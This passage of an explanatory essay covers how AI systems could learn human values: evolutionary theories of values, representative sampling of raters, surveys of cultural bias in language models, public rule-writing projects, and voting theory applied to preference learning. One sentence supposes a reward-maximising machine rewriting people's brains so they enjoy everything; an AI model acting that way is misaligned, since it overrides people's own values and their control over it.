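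The theory suggests how the grain societies could have grown different. Children in the society that keeps 20% might win praise for carrying grain to the common store, while children in the society that keeps 90% win it for filling the family's own jars. Children in both societies like praise, so as adults they value whatever earned it, and may keep valuing it after the praise stops.

A machine that used this theory would learn what each person finds rewarding, map the feelings attached to that person's concepts, and use the map to predict which outcomes they would favour. This would give it evidence that choices alone do not provide, because the brain processes wanting and liking separately and people can crave things they do not enjoy. Sotala would give priority to liking. This may help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because two accounts of a person that predict the same behaviour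 can differ on what she enjoys. But giving priority to liking is itself a normative assumption, which Sotala calls a preliminary conjecture. It could miss some of what people value, since mountaineers may dislike most of a climb and still value reaching the top.

Information about why people value something also helps an AI system apply their values when the world changes. American law once gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. A machine that had recorded only the old rule would have prohibited flights over private land without the owner's permission. With information about why landowners wanted the rule, it could have inferred that planes did them little harm.

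A machine that aimed to maximise reward might rewrite people's brains so that they enjoyed everything. Sotala would have it first check whether people would approve of the change, given their present values. He admits that his theory does not fully explain why people act against their own higher desires, and that in 2016 it was too loose to yield new predictions. The theory also allows any concept to be a value, so it describes how people acquire values but rules out very few.

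### Values as adaptations

Roger Dearnaley (2025), in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, defines human values more directly as the preferences about outcomes that people, as social animals, have evolved. Some of these adaptations serve a person's own family, such as wanting all the money in the town's bank vaults. Others make it possible to live together, such as the sense that nearly all of that money belongs to other people. The definition also covers a liking for flowers, parks and temperatures of about 24°C.

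Dearnaley accepts that these adaptations provide only a partial ordering. They clearly imply that killing everyone would be terrible, but they leave many other questions open. He expects societies to balance individual freedom and group cohesion differently, depending on their circumstances. If people who grow up in danger consistently put more weight on cohesion, and if that tendency is an adaptation, the machine should learn it. In the grain example, the machine would try to learn something like the scarcity rule, and would settle on a share only after learning how often harvests failed.

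Dearnaley also wants a theory for identifying people's mistakes, since behaviour alone is not enough to identify them. A love of sugar and fat suited our ancestors, but it now gives many people diabetes. The machine could respect the craving, follow the tastes people would have if they had evolved for modern life, or develop better versions of drugs such as Ozempic. Dearnaley concedes that evolutionary psychology does not determine which of these is right. Where a value does serious harm and there is no easy fix, he would ask what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, which is the idea behind coherent extrapolated volition. A reader called the proposal a continuation of that idea, and Dearnaley largely agreed.

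He is right not to choose values by their evolutionary success. Tooby and Cosmides stress that adaptations promote reproduction, which is quite different from happiness, health or well-being. A couple who use contraception to stop at two children may be poorly adapted to a world with contraceptives, but few such couples would want a machine to treat their choice as an error.

### Dominance and favouring one's own group

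Any baseline drawn from evolved psychology includes some ugly motives. Rage is one of Panksepp and Biven's seven systems, and a commenter on Dearnaley's proposal pointed out that people also evolved ambition and a drive to dominate, which would be dangerous in a machine.

Dearnaley answered that he wants the machine to learn the values the great majority of people share, and that it need not have every human motive itself. The commenter similarly noted that a machine can understand a taste for plants without demanding pot plants in its data centre. This distinction addresses the problem of a machine wanting power, but it doesn't address people's desire for power over one another.

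Dearnaley's definition does not cover questions on which people disagree. The commenter thought this would leave out a lot, because politics suggests that people split closer to half and half on questions they cannot settle individually. Dearnaley also left open what to do if 2 to 4% of people (160 to 320 million in a world of eight billion) turn out to have different genes for the values in question.

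People's evolved tendency to favour their own group raises a further difficulty. Dearnaley argues from the evolved sense of fairness that every member of a society counts equally, and that in a world joined by trade the society includes all of humanity. The commenter objected that evolved psychology favours the tribe, and that concern for everyone is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley agreed that this was true of our ancestors, but replied that in a crowded world with nuclear weapons it is intelligent to treat the whole species as the tribe. That is a good reason, but it comes from thinking about war and extinction rather than from evolved psychology. A designer who follows it has already decided which evolved motives to extend and which to restrain.

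### Whether an evolved origin discredits a value

Some arguments conclude that we have no reason to trust our values, because natural selection shaped them for helping our ancestors reproduce and would have done so whether or not they were correct. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, use an example to explain these arguments, which treat natural selection like a pill that causes beliefs. A woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that somebody gave her a pill that causes this belief. She might still be right, but she no longer has any reason to think so.

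If an evolutionary origin discredits every value, a designer has no values left to teach a machine, and any standard for choosing better ones is discredited too. Dearnaley avoids this problem by making no claim about moral truth. He wants the machine to learn what people value, and people still value those things whatever the cause. Dale and Saad point out that the origins still matter, because people may want to revise their values in light of evidence. For example, a man who learns that his distrust of foreigners is left over from ancient rivalries may want to get rid of it.

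Philosophers have also used debunking arguments against particular values, including egoism, the desire for retribution, and the preference for our own species. It is hard to know where such arguments should stop. Dale and Saad worry that a system which had correctly learned to discount favouritism towards one's own species might also discard the special importance of friends and family, because that too comes from tribal tendencies. Parental love has at least as good an evolutionary explanation as hostility to strangers, so anyone who endorses only the first must be judging them by something other than their origins.

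These arguments could also change the reference population. Dale and Saad suggest that a designer might exclude people whose preferences depend heavily on discredited beliefs about insiders and outsiders. This would be hard to do fairly, since most people probably have some bias of this kind, and the designer would have to decide how much bias justifies exclusion.

### What genes can specify

Dearnaley has written that one description of human values fits inside the genome. The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued that genes cannot specify most values directly. A concept such as death forms as a person learns about the world, and probably not in the same place in every brain, so there is no fixed set of neurons that genes could connect to fear. Genes can build simpler things, such as a reflex or a reward for sweet tastes, and the rest has to be learned.

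One critic replied that by this reasoning evolution could not have produced hearts or spines, since the genome cannot scan a finished heart either. The comparison is weak because hearts develop by much the same steps in every embryo, while two people can learn about death in very different ways.

A better reply is that genes can work through a cue that usually accompanies the concept. Most people find the thought of sex with a sibling repellent. One hypothesis, the Westermarck effect, is that people lose sexual interest in anyone they grew up with, which would produce the aversion without any gene for recognising siblings. Dearnaley gives the example of snakes. People appear to recognise snakes as a category and learn very quickly which ones to fear, though they do not seem to be born afraid of them.

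If Turner is right, the genome describes a learner more than a set of values. This fits Sotala's theory, and Dearnaley's definition still holds wherever a cue reliably leads people to the same value. But to work out what adults value, a designer would need to know their experiences as well as their genes.

### Testing evolutionary explanations

Evolutionary explanations are much easier to think of than to test. Dearnaley admits this, and says that much of the field may currently consist of plausible just-so stories. He suggests, for example, that people like flowers because flowers once marked good places to gather food. But people might simply like bright colours.

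Tooby and Cosmides distinguish adaptations from by-products and random noise. The whiteness of bone, for example, is a by-product, because selection favoured bone for being rigid. To identify adaptations, they look for evidence of "special design", a fit between a trait and a problem that is too close to be an accident. The story about flowers would be more convincing if people remembered the locations of flowering food plants better than they remembered other colourful things. *Evolutionary psychology*, a set of notes on the field, says that adaptations are hard to tell from by-products but that the difficulty is often exaggerated, and it treats such problems as reasons for caution, not for giving up.

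A machine that designs parks doesn't need to know why people like flowers. Dearnaley himself says that their liking flowers is reason enough to plant them. The explanation matters more when a machine has to predict what people will want in conditions nobody has experienced. A false explanation could do the most harm there, because the machine would have no observations with which to correct it.

### What a learner could use now

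A learner could start by expecting nearly everyone to feel fear, care about close family and want company. These expectations rest on observations of people and other mammals, so they would hold even if every account of how the motives evolved were wrong. The learner should treat any strength of each motive as possible, and leave some probability that a particular person lacks it. It should also record whether people were hungry or in danger when they made a choice, and ask whether they enjoyed the result. It should not overrule what people say they want merely because an evolutionary account suggests they are mistaken.

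Designers have to measure the strengths of the motives in living people, and the result depends on which people they study. If they measured w only in the last grain society, the learner's starting estimate would be that every family puts a weight of 0.9 on itself. Studying the two motives more closely would not reveal the error, because families in all four societies have both.

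## Learning from a representative sample of people

Designers can't question eight billion people about their values, but they could question a representative sample. In the grain example, such a sample of 100 people would contain 60 from the first society, 25 from the second, 10 from the third and 5 from the last.

An AI system learns somebody's values even if its designers never think about sampling. A language model mostly learns the values of the people who wrote its training text and the people the developer paid to compare its answers.

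### The baseline nobody chose

Much of a language model's training text comes from the web, so people who write a lot online influence the model more than people who write little, and people without internet access have almost no influence. The raters who compare the model's answers can also be a very small group. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes an early public dataset of 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from 115 people, an average of about 1,470 each.

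In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested whose values a model picks up this way. They used the World Values Survey, which asks representative samples of adults in many countries about subjects such as religion, family, trust and politics. They asked OpenAI's GPT each question 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. GPT answered most like people in the United States and Uruguay, and least like people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

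Across 49 countries, the match between GPT and the local population fell as cultural distance from the United States rose, with a correlation of −0.70. Its correlation with national income per person was stronger, at 0.85, so the result may have as much to do with wealth as with American culture. When asked how an average person might describe themselves, GPT listed mostly personal traits, as Westerners tend to, and few family or social roles.

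Later models lean the same way. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave ten survey questions to 12 models, including four from China and one built for Arabic speakers. They placed the answers on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which compares populations on two scales. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress physical and economic security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual freedom. Two models refused too many questions to be placed, and the other ten all landed in the self-expression half.

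The exact position of a single model is much less certain. When Nguyen and Ahmad changed only the tone of their instructions, one model moved by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. To find out how often such noise drowns out real differences, they calculated a ratio for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

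The ratio of total noise to the difference between models was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. This is a strict test because it adds two independent sources of noise, which overstates their joint effect since they partly cancel out. For example, if the two kinds of noise are 0.6 and 0.8 and the models differ by 1.2, the ratio is 1.17. Combining the noise in the usual way for independent errors would give 0.83. Even so, a claim that some model is closer to Norway than to Canada deserves little weight.

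A model that talks to Nigerians may not answer as Nigerians would. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports an audit of how GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini responded to personal dilemmas set in ten countries. On average, their responses were more individualist than local survey answers, and the gap was largest for Nigeria. For Japan, however, their responses were less individualist than local survey answers, apparently because the models relied on an old stereotype.

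Questioning a model in other languages doesn't solve the problem either. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, an older model, moral questions in the languages of each country. Its answers varied by language but still matched people's best in English-speaking and Western European countries. In nearly every country, its answers were harsher on fare-dodging and cheating on taxes than the population's.

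Models also understate how much people disagree. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models answering as a "typical person" gave answers that fell among those of Catholic European countries and varied far less than real people's. A designer who used such a model to represent the public would therefore get the wrong average and too little variation.

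### How a thousand people can stand for millions

To draw a sample, researchers need a sampling frame, a list of the people they could select, such as a register of addresses. In simple random sampling, everyone on the list has the same chance of selection. If a proportion p of a random sample of n people gives some answer, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In about 95 of every 100 samples, the true proportion in the population will be within the margin of error of the sample's result. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, and is then about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and 10 points for 100. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. The size of the population hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a sample of 1,000 people can describe India about as precisely as it can Belgium.

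Surveys rarely achieve simple random sampling, because many people refuse to take part. Researchers often set quotas instead, deciding in advance how many people to recruit from each group. They can also use weights, which make some answers count more than others. A group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

Suppose researchers survey 100 people in the grain example, first with equal quotas and then with quotas that follow population:

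| Family keeps | Equal quotas | Weight under equal quotas | Quotas by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 people | 2.4 | 60 people |
| 40% | 25 people | 1 | 25 people |
| 60% | 25 people | 0.4 | 10 people |
| 90% | 25 people | 0.2 | 5 people |

The equal quotas give the average per society, 52.5%, and the quotas by population give the average per person, 32.5%. Applying the weights to the first sample also gives 32.5%. A designer cannot use sampling theory to decide which of the two averages the machine should use.

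Equal quotas have a practical advantage even for a designer who wants to count people equally. A survey of 1,000 people with quotas by population would include only 50 from the last society, giving a margin of error of about 14 points for their views. Equal quotas would include 250 and cut that margin to about 6 points, but the overall result would be less precise. On a question where opinion varies as much within each society as between societies, the equal-quota sample, weighted by population, would be about as precise as a simple random sample of 575, so its overall margin would grow from 3 points to 4.

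The margin of error covers only random variation in who is sampled. Suppose half the people in the first society are offline and think a family should keep 15%, while the other half are online and say 25%. The society's average is 20%, but an online survey would find 25%. Even with that society weighted by its full population, the survey's overall average would be 35.5% instead of 32.5%. Recruiting a million more people online would shrink the margin of error almost to nothing, but the overall average would still be 3 points too high.

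### Asking the public for rules

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let a sample of the public write rules for a language model. They built on Constitutional AI, in which developers write principles in ordinary language and a model uses them to judge answers during training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals. The participants were chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region.

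The 1,002 participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and instructions that the model could not follow, 275 statements remained. If the votes had been spread evenly over those, each would have had about 139, with a margin of error of 8 points. The result for a single statement was therefore much less certain than if all 1,002 participants had voted on it.

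A computer program sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. A statement that 90% of both groups supported would score 0.81. One with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other would score 0.57, however small the second group was. They kept statements that scored above about 0.72. They chose that cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's own list of principles contained 95.

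The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it was more likely to reframe the question positively than to refuse. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model behaved as the public wanted, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the process is practical than that it worked.

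OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that asked people to judge examples rather than write rules. The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

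People agreed with that model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it refers to pairs of answers, choosing at random would produce 50% agreement. The ranking model had also learned from data about human preferences, so some of its agreement with people may have come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

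OpenAI looked for changes to the document that would narrow the gaps. A reasoning model proposed some, and a researcher who had read the participants' explanations proposed others. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that people would want a model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others, and set some aside as impractical or contrary to its principles. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

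The public therefore advised OpenAI but did not decide anything. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), public feedback is one of several sources of changes, and staff from across the company approve the final text. Some of this control is reasonable because participants judged one conversation at a time, and someone who is happy for a model to write a persuasive political message may not have thought about a million such messages before an election. But staff who can reject any proposal also have values, and nobody selected them to represent the public.

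### What raters can choose between

Hannah Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset (2024) was an early attempt to collect preferences from a much wider group than the usual raters. It covers 1,500 people in 75 countries, with samples from the United Kingdom and the United States that match their censuses. But Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues point out in *PLURAL* (2026) that more than 65% of the participants were white and more than 40% came from those two countries.

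A good sample of raters is not enough if all the answers they see are alike. Suppose a grieving person writes to a chatbot. Some people would want it to mention the comfort of faith, while others would want a secular reply. If the developer's model offers four secular replies, religious raters can choose only the one they dislike least. Similarly, if a survey in the grain example offered only "keep 20%" and "keep 30%", people from the other three societies would all choose 30%, and the survey could not show that they want 40%, 60% and 90%.

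Zhang and colleagues tested how common this is. They recruited 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, with nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. Two answers were written to express opposite values, a third was written to balance them, and the fourth was a language model's ordinary reply. The researchers then collected answers to the same requests from 21 language models.

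In every country, people's preferences spread widely across both scales of the Inglehart-Welzel map. The models' English answers clustered in the secular, self-expressive corner and matched only 41% of people's preference scores. The clustering was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional answers. A model based on GPT-4o scored the answers and agreed with the researchers' own labels 80 to 91% of the time. The 41% figure could therefore be off, but the difference in spread between people and models is large.

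Developers usually get variety by running a model several times with some randomness, but this mostly changes the wording. On average across the models, 15% of the sets of four answers produced this way contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that stressed security. Asking a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models to favour particular values, using either the ordinary sets of answers or the more varied ones. Models trained on the varied sets expressed the intended value better than the original models about 70 to 90% of the time, while those trained on the ordinary sets did so only slightly more often than chance. This shows that models can learn a value from training when the answers differ. But a language model chose the preferred answers, so the experiment didn't test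 whether people would like the results.

The researchers used the varied sets to build a public dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The annotators are a separate group from the 15,000 people in the survey and are less representative. A subset of 2,215 is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education or region.

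### Making training data from old surveys

Collecting new comparisons in every country would be slow and expensive. For PLURAL, Agarwal and colleagues instead started from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. Interviewers for the combined survey questioned 156,658 people in 92 countries, mostly face to face. The researchers selected 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's make-up by sex, age and education, and kept only the questions about what people ought to do.

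Survey answers are too short to train a chatbot, so language models expanded them. Given a participant's background and answers, a model generated a situation, a response this person would probably prefer, and one they would probably reject. For someone who rated family as more important than leisure, it might describe a user who must choose between going on holiday and caring for a sick parent. This produced about 500,000 examples from 2,000 people.

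With a hundred people per country, each survey question has a margin of error of about 10 points. PLURAL's half a million examples don't reduce that error, because they are about 250 elaborations of each person's answers, with details supplied by models that have the biases the project is trying to correct. Still, real survey answers seem to help. For India, training on PLURAL cut the error on a separate measure of national values by 18.1%, compared with 7% for the same number of examples from invented personas.

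Agarwal and colleagues trained separate models for five countries and compared them with a profile of national values based on more than 17,000 middle managers. Errors fell by 15.7% for Japan to 27.7% for India. They also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of their country. People chose the trained model's answer over the original model's 66% of the time overall, although the result for Brazil (58%) could have been due to chance. The researchers selected prompts on which the two models differed most, so users would probably notice less difference in ordinary conversations.

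Training also erased most of the differences between countries, so a system can fail to represent people even when it learns from a survey that represents them well. The trained models kept about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles, and a model trained on Japanese answers and one trained on Zimbabwean answers were much more alike than Japan and Zimbabwe are. A simpler form of training, which imitates the preferred answers without using the rejected ones, kept about 30%.

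The equal quota of 100 people per country does no harm when each country has its own model. If a developer pooled the data to train one model for everybody, each Zimbabwean would count for more than eighty times as much as each Indian. A developer who noticed this problem could correct it with weights.

Survey answers include prejudices, and PLURAL keeps them. If a participant said that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to a job than women, the models wrote examples defending that view. Agarwal and colleagues did this so that the data would reflect what people said, and left it to others to decide what to do with these values.

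Some evidence suggests that wider representation can conflict with human rights. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compared five models and found that those with less Western values were 2 to 4% more likely to produce statements that violated human rights, especially about gender. Some models agreed that a husband should always know where his wife is. But the five models also differed in age and training, so their cultural range may not explain the difference. A designer who wants to exclude such views can openly set limits that no survey result can override, which would be more honest than choosing a sample in which few people hold such views.

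### Differences within a country

National samples can hide disagreements between the groups inside them. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe HUMAINE, a project in which 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom each talked to two unnamed models at once and chose the better one. The researchers recruited participants by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and weighted the results to match census data.

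Age made the most difference to the rankings. Among the 28 models tested, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth. A sample of mostly young crowdworkers could therefore have ranked a different model first.

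All three researchers work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants, so they have an interest in showing that careful recruitment matters. The finding is still plausible, but it is about which chatbot people like, and people can like a chatbot for its tone. When participants compared the models on trust, ethics and safety, they called 65% of the comparisons ties, compared with 10% when they picked an overall winner. Ordinary conversations on topics people choose seem to reveal little about their moral values.

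*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models' answers with survey data from 30 European countries and finds that the models match some social groups better than others. A model whose answers are too Western for Nigeria can therefore still misrepresent many Europeans.

Open-ended questions reveal disagreements that rankings miss. PRISM's participants described in their own words how an AI system should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted these descriptions by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and every other value came up in less than a quarter. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted the opinions of experts, and some wanted the model to state unpopular views.

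People disagreed on other points, including safety restrictions and whether a model should behave like a human. The percentages are approximate because two people who sorted the same descriptions agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The percentages also describe only English-speaking crowdworkers, so the usual 2.5-point margin of error for 1,500 people doesn't hold if the results are applied to the whole world.

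### People outside the sample

A sample can represent only the population it is drawn from, so the designers of a survey must first decide whose values count, a question Seth Baum calls standing. Collective Constitutional AI surveyed American adults but screened out those who knew nothing about generative AI, because such people had given unusable answers in a trial. The screening excluded people whom chatbots can still affect, for example by replacing them at work or writing letters they receive.

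Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that helps doctors write clinical notes. The doctor is the user, but the notes also affect patients, their families and insurers. A representative sample of users would include only doctors. The designer would need a sample of everyone the system affects, but there is rarely a list of those people.

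Language requirements also exclude people. OpenAI required participants to read English, although they could explain their choices in their own language. In the survey for Community Alignment, Indian participants could use Hindi or English. YouGov matched the sample to India's population by age, gender, education and region, but someone who reads only Tamil could not take part. Giving more weight to the answers of other people from Tamil Nadu would correct Tamils' share of the sample, but it would not show what those who read only Tamil think.

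Nearly every survey made for AI misses people who are offline, because these surveys recruit through websites. Atari and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that about 3.6 billion people lack internet access. Online recruitment also limits researchers who want to include poorer countries. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, could not test their models with people in Zimbabwe or Malaysia because the recruitment website had too few participants there. Older values surveys cover the world better than the AI surveys because their interviewers go from house to house and can reach people who are offline, but they were not designed to ask how a machine should behave.

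Children are easier to find and harder to question. The World Values Survey interviews only adults. The effect of leaving a group out depends on its size and on how much it disagrees with everyone else:

error in the average = proportion left out × (average of those included − average of those left out)

Suppose the quarter of living people who are under 15 wanted families to get ten percentage points less of the grain than adults wanted them to get. Excluding these children would then raise the average by 2.5 points. Older children could answer many survey questions themselves. Parents could answer for younger ones, but they would be reporting what they want for their children, and families with many children would gain influence.

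Future people can't answer a survey, but researchers could ask living people how much a machine should protect their descendants. The answers would show how much today's adults care about future people, which may be much less than future people would ask for. A designer who thinks future people have standing must therefore protect them another way, such as by forbidding the machine to use up the seed grain, regardless of the survey's results.

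### What a quick answer reveals

Surveys can reach thousands of people because they take little time. PRISM's participants typically finished a survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes, and their descriptions of a good AI system averaged 40 words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat these descriptions as "top of mind" preferences, which may depend on what people had recently seen in the news. If truthfulness came to mind for 49%, the other 51% may care about it just as much but have thought of something else.

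Some of the errors in quick answers cancel out. If each person's answer about the grain is off by 15 points in a random direction, the average of 1,000 answers will typically be off by only half a point. But if the wording of the question makes everybody answer 5 points too high, the average will be 5 points too high however many people respond. Researchers can detect such effects by giving different wordings to random halves of the sample, as pollsters often do.

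A choice between two answers also doesn't show why the person made it. Someone may prefer an answer because it is kind, because it is short, or because it agrees with their religion, and a model that infers the wrong reason will apply the preference in the wrong situations. Annotators for Community Alignment explained 44% of their choices in writing, which should help. Many PRISM participants also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do if a user asks, and a single comparison cannot record that distinction.

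Quick answers are probably good enough for questions people have already thought about, such as whether a chatbot should invent sources. They are less reliable on questions most people have never considered, such as whether a machine should obey a government that has cancelled elections. OpenAI says people need more context and time to deliberate before their answers can settle trade-offs between principles. Researchers could pay people to spend a weekend discussing such questions, but people with two jobs or small children would be less likely to come, so the better answers might come from a less representative group.

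## Turning many people's values into one target

Suppose all 100 million people in the grain example answered a survey truthfully. The designer would know exactly how many people favour each share, but a machine that sets one share for everybody would still need an aggregation rule to turn the four answers into one.

The average per person is 32.5%, which no society supports. Averaging may be acceptable for grain, because someone who wants 20% would presumably rather have 32.5% than 40%. Averaging would be disastrous for deciding which side of the road to drive on, because if half the people say left and half say right, the average is the middle of the road.

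The median is 20%, which 60 million people do support. It is also an average of 12.5 points from the share each person favours, compared with 15 points for the mean. But the views of the other 40 million people have no effect on it. If they all decided that families should keep everything, the median would still be 20%.

The two rules also differ in whether people can gain by lying. If the 25 million people who want 40% claimed to want 70%, the average would rise from 32.5% to exactly 40%, the figure they want. The same lie would not change the median.

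### The rule inside preference learning

Fitting one set of scores to raters who disagree also combines their preferences (Halpern, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies which aggregation rule this amounts to.

They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data. The rater's identity is usually hidden in this sense, because developers pool everyone's answers. In that case, they proved, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the options in the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule. With three options, the Borda count gives an option 2 points each time a voter ranks it first, 1 point for second and 0 for last. The points count how many rivals the option beats on each ballot, so the same ranking comes from comparisons:

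Borda score of a = average of P(a chosen over b) across the other options b

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers, A, B and C:

| Raters | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | B | C |
| 40 | B | C | A |

Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three options A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. B wins, although A would beat either rival in a head-to-head vote. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the pairwise comparisons in these rankings puts B ahead of A by about 0.31, which implies that 58% of raters would choose B over A, when only 40% would. Recruiting more raters from the same two groups would not correct the error.

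C causes this result even though it is nobody's first choice. If raters compared only A and B, A would win by 60 to 40. The proof also assumes unlimited data and raters who see every pair equally often. If they compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared either with C, A would win. A developer can therefore change the winner by choosing which answers to show and how often, even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

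B may still be the better choice, since 40 raters rank A last and nobody ranks B last. If the other 60 only slightly prefer A and the 40 strongly dislike it, most people would probably call B the fairer result. But the comparisons don't measure how strongly raters feel.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grants, and the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grants benefits users by 3.2 units on average, but 80% of users who compare the two answers would choose the one that leaves them out. If the poorer students gained only 2 units, users would lose 0.4 units on average, but their choices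 would be the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Preference learning does rank options by average benefit if people's differences from the average follow the same pattern for every option. That condition fails when a minority has far more at stake on one option than on the others. They also warn that counting strength of feeling gives more influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

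Their partial remedy is to have the model learn a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. When the researchers combined the two, the figure fell to 53%, so the method can detect a disagreement that nobody recorded.

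The researchers then ranked answers by the bottom of their range, which penalises any answer that some raters would score very low. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful, one version of the model had preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time. The new ranking reduced this to 13% without changing the model's accuracy on helpfulness. This is good for safety, but it replaces the Borda count with something close to a veto for whoever objects most. On a topic such as religion, where almost every answer offends somebody, such a model might favour answers with very little content.

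### Raters who misreport

People can also manipulate a Borda count. The 60 raters who want A could falsely rank B last, which would give A 120 points, C 100 and B 80. If the other 40 expected this, they could falsely rank C first, because they prefer C to A. C would then win with 140 points, although every rater truly prefers B to C.

Paid raters probably have little reason to lie about their preferences today, because one person's comparisons hardly affect a model and few raters know what the others will say. A political party or a company that could recruit thousands of raters would have much more reason to. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed that any rule that picks one winner without using chance can reward lying if at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order. The only exceptions are rules that always pick the same person's favorite among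 those options.

A designer can avoid this by using chance. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that give people no reason to misreport. A key example is random dictatorship, in which the machine picks one person at random and does what that person wants. Nobody gains by lying, because their answer matters only if the machine picks them. In the grain example, the expected share is again 32.5%, but there is a 5% chance that families everywhere keep 90%. Few people would accept that gamble for a decision the machine makes only once.

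### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It would be natural to look for a better voting rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that every rule of a certain kind has a serious flaw. The rule takes each person's ranking of three or more options, whatever those rankings are, and produces one consistent ranking for the group. Arrow showed that no such rule can meet three conditions together:

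1. If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
2. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
3. No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

The Borda count breaks the second condition because C's presence changed the order of A and B. Majority voting on each pair meets all three conditions, but it doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of people rank the options A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can match these majorities, because A's score would have to be higher than itself.

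*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a cycle like this becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows, if their preferences can take any form. Real preferences usually have more structure. If everyone prefers whichever share is closer to their own ideal, as in the grain example, majority votes between shares can't form a cycle, and the median ideal beats every other share. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply in that case because it assumes the voting rule must work for every possible set of rankings.

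The theorem also concerns rules that use only rankings. If a designer could measure each person's gain from each option on a common scale, adding up the gains would meet versions of all three conditions, but such a scale is hard to find. A machine that uses a partial ordering, which can leave some pairs of options unranked, can respect unanimous preferences without breaking any of the three conditions.

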